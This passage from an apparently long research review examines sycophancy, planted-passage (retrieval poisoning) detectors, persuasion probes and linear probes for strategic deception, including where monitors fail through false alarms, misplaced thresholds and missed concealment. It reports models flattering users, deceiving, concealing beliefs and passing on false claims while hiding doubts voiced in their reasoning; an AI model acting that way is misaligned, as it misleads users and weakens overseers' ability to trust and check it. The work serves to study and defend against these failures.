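If w is 0.5 and the gradient ∂ℓ/∂w is −0.2, the predicted change in ℓ is 0.1, so removing the weight should make the reply less likely. They averaged this predicted change over 512 sycophantic replies. After protecting the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, they set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

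On new questions with the same kinds of user pressure, the share of answers that changed fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Most general abilities changed little, including the ability to learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so the pruned models could still use their context.

They had also become less responsive to reliable sources, although the examples used to choose the weights included no such sources. The next table shows how much a claim moved the log odds of the answer it supported, before and after pruning.

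| Model | Claim | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | User supports a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama | Reliable source supports the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen | User supports a wrong answer | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen | Reliable source supports the right answer | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of useful corrections proportionally more than the influence of the user's mistakes. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, so some of the reduction in the influence of useful corrections may be avoidable.

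The researchers then chose weights again using only claims from reliable sources. These weights overlapped with the sycophancy weights by 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen, while weights chosen for recalling facts overlapped with them by about 1%. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave an overlap of 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen. Sycophancy and the response to reliable sources therefore seem to share only part of their mechanism.

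Pruning did not consistently reduce other kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's work. A probe trained to detect factual sycophancy was about 99% accurate on familiar kinds of pressure but only about 51% accurate on an unfamiliar kind, in which users challenged an earlier answer. Its AUROC in that case was still about 0.8, so its ranking of examples transferred much better than its cut-off.

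### Adding a truth probe to the source experiment

Shapira's experiments are good evidence that factual sycophancy is not just an attempt to please the user, but they don't show that the models came to represent the false claims as true. A model might defer to a professor as it defers to a user, by repeating an answer that it still represents as false. The shared weights could belong to a mechanism for repeating whatever the prompt asserts. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly establish what a model "thinks" beyond what it says.

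Researchers could study this by running the source experiment on an open model and recording a truth score for the suggested answer. They would keep only the cases where the model changed its answer, then compare the score with and without the claim in the prompt.

| Score after the user's claim | Score after the professor's claim | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | The model updates on both claims |
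| stays low | rises | The model updates on the professor's claim but only goes along with the user |
| stays low | stays low | The model goes along with both, or the probe tracks only memory |

If both scores are low, the experimenter could try a prompt that contains a sound proof. If the score still didn't rise, the probe would probably be tracking memory. If both scores rise, the probe might just be responding to any mention of an answer. To check, the experimenter could put the same claim in a line of dialogue from a novel, where it provides no evidence, and see whether the score still rises. Repeating the measurements after pruning the 1,000 weights would show whether they change how the model assesses a claim or only how readily it repeats one.

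## What a monitor for manipulation can and cannot see

People use "manipulation" for two problems with language models. Somebody may mislead the model through its context, for example by planting a false passage where the model will retrieve it, pressing a false claim in a chat, or drawing it into a long delusional conversation. The model may also mislead its user. For example, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that a chatbot can talk people into a conspiracy theory.

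A truth probe could monitor for both problems by raising an alarm whenever the model makes a statement that the probe scores low. Which cases it catches depends on what the score tracks. In the table, the model has stored Canberra as the capital of Australia but tells the user that the capital is Sydney.

| Situation | Memory-tracking probe | Context-tracking probe |
|---|---|---|
| A planted passage names Sydney, and the model repeats it | alarm | no alarm |
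| Australia has moved its capital to Sydney since training, and the model repeats an accurate news report | false alarm | no alarm |
| A document in the prompt names Canberra, and the model misleads the user | alarm | alarm |
| The prompt contains no document, and the model misleads the user | alarm | no basis for a score |

A probe that tracks the supplied context can detect when a model contradicts its documents, but not when it repeats a falsehood from them. In practice, what a probe tracks may also change. In the conversation about chakras that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, the probe came to rank false answers above true ones, so a monitor built on it would have stopped raising alarms just as the model adopted the false claims. Ordinary truth probes also gave sycophantic answers almost the same scores as honest ones.

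### Counting the false alarms

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. In 100 cases, the prompt contains a planted claim that contradicts the model's correct stored answer. In another 300, the prompt contains a correct update to an outdated stored answer. The other 600 involve no conflict. The model adopts 60% of the planted claims, which produces 60 wrong answers, and 90% of the updates, which produces 270 right ones.

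A monitor that flags every departure from memory raises 60 + 270 = 330 alarms, of which only 60 (18%) point to a planted claim. A monitor that follows the context raises none of these alarms, because all 330 answers agree with the prompt. It might flag only the 70 cases in which the model kept its stored answer, and in 40 of those the model correctly resisted a planted claim.

If the operator automatically replaced each of the 330 flagged answers with the stored one, this would correct 60 answers but make 270 right answers wrong. Total errors, including the 30 updates the model had already missed, would rise from 90 to 300. In their tests of agent memory, Ding and Wu distinguish missed updates, a sign of excessive stability, from absorbed falsehoods, a sign of excessive plasticity.

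Adding a source score doesn't raise the share of correct alarms above 18%. A source probe that is right 80% of the time, about as accurate as the AttriWiki probe was on conflicts, would label 264 of the 330 answers as coming from context. Of these, 48 would be planted claims and 216 would be updates. The share of correct alarms would still be 18%, and the monitor would now miss 12 planted claims. The source score is more useful for the context-following monitor, which can at least use it to list the answers that someone should check against their documents.

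The operator could also run a no-context baseline, asking each question again without the documents and comparing the answers. This flags the same 330 answers without a probe and also shows what the model would otherwise have said. But if 5% of the 600 answers without a conflict also change by chance, there will be 30 more false alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct will fall to 17%.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) instead uses re-asking to test whether persuasion changed a model's belief. After GPT-4o-mini gave in to an argument, the experimenters repeated the original question without the argument and treated a changed answer as a genuine change of belief. But if the new prompt carried nothing over from the conversation, a changed answer could only reflect chance variation, because the weights had stayed the same.

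Neither a source score nor a baseline can distinguish a planted claim from a correct update, because in both cases the model had a different answer stored and followed the prompt. Distinguishing them requires information about the source, such as who wrote the passage and whether independent sources agree with it. Suppose a source check correctly identifies 80% of the planted claims and wrongly flags 10% of the updates. Applied to the 330 flagged answers, it would leave 48 + 27 = 75 alarms, 64% of which would be planted claims.

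The model's own judgement is a poor substitute for such a check. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) cites a finding by Bajaj and Tiganj that models are more likely to accept claims from self-described experts, even when the claims are wrong. Showing a model its own baseline answer doesn't solve the problem either. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested this on two small models given false medical evidence. Their reasoning showed more awareness that the evidence was implausible, but they still tended to accept it. Warnings from a stronger model had a similar effect.

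### Detecting planted passages

Planted evidence can change the advice a model gives people. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), fabricated evidence changed 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's suggestions in a test of 800 requests for advice on questions such as whether to get vaccinated.

Several detectors look for planted passages in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages for each question and adds them to the prompt. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on activations from every layer at the last token of the prompt. It learned to distinguish "poisoned" examples, in which planted text had led the model to give the attacker's answer, such as "Fuji" for the world's highest mountain, from examples in which the model had answered correctly from accurate passages. Across three sets of questions and five models, the detector caught 97.0% to 99.9%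 of the attacker's answers, with false-alarm rates of 0.1% to 7.0%.

Tan and colleagues did not separately test accurate passages that contradict the model's memory, so their published error rates don't show how the detector would treat correct updates. In the invented example, a detector that caught 98% of the adopted planted claims and flagged 1% of all other answers would raise about 68 alarms, 86% of them correct. But if it had learned to detect any conflict with memory, it might also flag 98% of the adopted updates. It would then raise about 330 alarms, only 18% of them correct.

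The detector might also be responding to the style of the planted text, which came from automated attack methods. Tan and colleagues tested its robustness by adding spelling and grammar mistakes, but only to the clean passages. If anything, this makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, retested the method on questions that require facts from several documents and obtained AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.75. Their own detector measures how the model divides its attention among the retrieved documents. If w_k is the share that document k receives, after an adjustment for length, the spread of attention is

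H = −Σ w_k log w_k

With five documents and equal shares of 0.2, H is 1.61. If two planted documents receive 0.4 each and the other three split the rest evenly, H falls to 1.27. A linear classifier that used H and related measures had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.93. It also worked when the model did not give the attacker's answer, so it detects the presence of a planted document rather than the document's effect on the model.

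This detector might also flag an accurate update. An attacker writes a planted document to deliver one answer, whereas the questions in this test normally require the model to combine evidence. A genuine document that answered the question directly might attract just as much attention. The experiment can't rule this out because the clean prompts contained only ordinary retrieved documents.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) notes that there has been relatively little research on detecting planted passages. Its method looks for the words in the retrieved documents that drive an answer. This suits the problem well because it gives a human checker a specific passage to investigate.

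### Detecting persuasion

Persuasive text can be true. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained linear probes on the activations of a small Llama model as it read conversations in which one party tried to persuade the other. They used about 100 synthetic examples per class. On another set of synthetic conversations, the probe for successful persuasion reached an AUROC of 1.0 one turn before the end. In conversations between people about giving to charity, its AUROC peaked near the middle, when people usually announced their decision.

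The probe sometimes scored friendliness as persuasion. In one conversation its score dropped sharply when the person refused to donate, but rose again when the two wished each other a nice day. It also doesn't measure whether the persuader's claims are true, so an honest appeal for a good charity would count as persuasion just as much as a conspiracy theory. A reviewer could use such a probe to choose which part of a long conversation to read, but would still have to decide whether any manipulation took place.

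### Probes for strategic deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) is an influential study of models that mislead their users. Von Klinski and colleagues describe its training data. One probe was trained on true scientific statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, with the last five tokens of each statement left out. Another was trained on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

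In the first of these training sets, the same true statement appears under both labels, so the label does not depend on its truth. Such data may suit a detector of dishonest intent, but it gives no reason to expect the detector's score to track whether a statement is true.

According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained on contrasting instructions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception left out of training. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each reply. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on the role-playing test fell to 73.2%.

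A probe can have a high AUROC but a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many with far too many false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn and only 18.9% at 1% per turn. If false alarms on different turns were independent, an honest run of 20 turns would have a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of at least one false alarm at the 2% rate.

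*AgentDecept* probed the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts of a Gemini agent's work. The probe could detect signs of deception in the transcripts but had no access to what Gemini had stored. A combined detector that also covered concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% of deceptive runs at the 2% setting. An agent can conceal or equivocate without saying anything false, so even a truth probe that tracked the world perfectly could miss both.

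Detection can also depend on what comes before the reply. Von Klinski and colleagues ran a role-playing experiment that included both of the 2025 probes. In the first setup, Llama 3.3 70B gave its truthful replies after an ordinary assistant prompt and its false ones after a character prompt, so a probe could distinguish them by the prompt alone. In the second setup, both kinds of reply followed the character prompt.

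| Probe's training data | AUROC with different prompts | AUROC with the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |

The last line is for a probe from another research group, and it suggests that training data can prevent this particular failure.

The instruction-based probe also did worse on the models Cooney trained to conceal beliefs, even though Cooney refitted it for each one. Its median AUROC fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest replies, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The scores still partly separated lies from honest replies, but the alarm threshold was no longer in the right place.

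### Do models disclose the conflict?

Users would depend less on monitors if models pointed out when a document contradicts the answer they would give without it. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, measured how often five recent models do so. They chose advanced questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, then had a language model write documents supporting a wrong answer. In one example, a patient with a stab wound needs the fluid around his heart drained, but the document recommends draining the space around his lungs.

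In a multiple-choice test that also drew on two older datasets, the models had to justify each answer in a few sentences. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict. On most datasets, the models usually chose the document's answer. The psychology documents misled them most often, and the models mentioned those conflicts least.

Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep their stored answer, so mentions were even rarer when the model adopted the supplied claim, which is when a warning was most needed. If the same pattern held in the invented example, fewer than 20 of the 60 successful planted claims would come with a warning.

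Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user. The two kinds of manipulation can overlap in these cases, because somebody has misled the model with a false document and the model passes on the claim without the doubt it had written in its reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch this, but it would work less well with Claude, which mentioned conflicts far more often in its justifications than in its reasoning.

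Luo and colleagues then gave the models realistic tasks, such as using the document to expand personal study notes or to update an emergency department's treatment protocol. The models nearly always mentioned the conflict when the document's claim was least plausible, but only about 25% of the time when it was most plausible. The higher stakes of a hospital protocol made little difference. The models also occasionally reported a conflict with an accurate document, so a warning doesn't prove the document is wrong.

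The same five models gave the plausibility ratings, and the top rating meant that a claim agreed with established knowledge. The models may therefore have given no warning about the most plausible documents because they believed them. But a missing warning is weak evidence of belief. Sutradhar and Roger penalised models in training for mentioning the part of the prompt that supplied a false claim, and they acknowledge that this could teach a model to stop mentioning that part without changing how much it believes the claim.

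### Screening and certification

Cooney distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they can help alongside other tools, even if they detect only something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that they can support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is a 95% probability the model does not believe it has a particular goal.

Screening can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. In the invented example, planted claims succeed in 60 of 1,000 answers. Checking the 330 answers that depart from the model's memory finds all 60, while checking 330 at random would find about 20. If each check takes only a quick look at the source, the monitor is well worth using even though only 18% of its alarms are correct. A linear probe also adds little computation, because the model has already computed the activations. There is some evidence that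 the method will remain useful as models become more capable. Across 31 models, Cooney found that detectors were better at catching prompted lies in the more capable ones.

The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence. The context-following monitor would pass all 60 planted claims that the model adopted. The memory-tracking monitor would pass 670 answers, at least 30 of them out of date. To interpret a reassuring score, an operator would need to know which standard the probe was following in that prompt, and the score doesn't show this.

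A probe that passes every known test can also fail. Cooney's own probe reads a model's activations while the model answers the question "Did you lie?" On Gemma 4, it scored almost perfectly on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues had built to separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it. But when true and false replies followed the same character prompt, its AUROC was 0.171, so it usually ranked the false reply as more honest. Something the three tests didn't cover must have reversed the ranking.

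To certify honesty with the probe, researchers would also need to test it on models whose beliefs they had established by other means. Cooney points out that this is circular, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test a detector only on lies that another method can already uncover.
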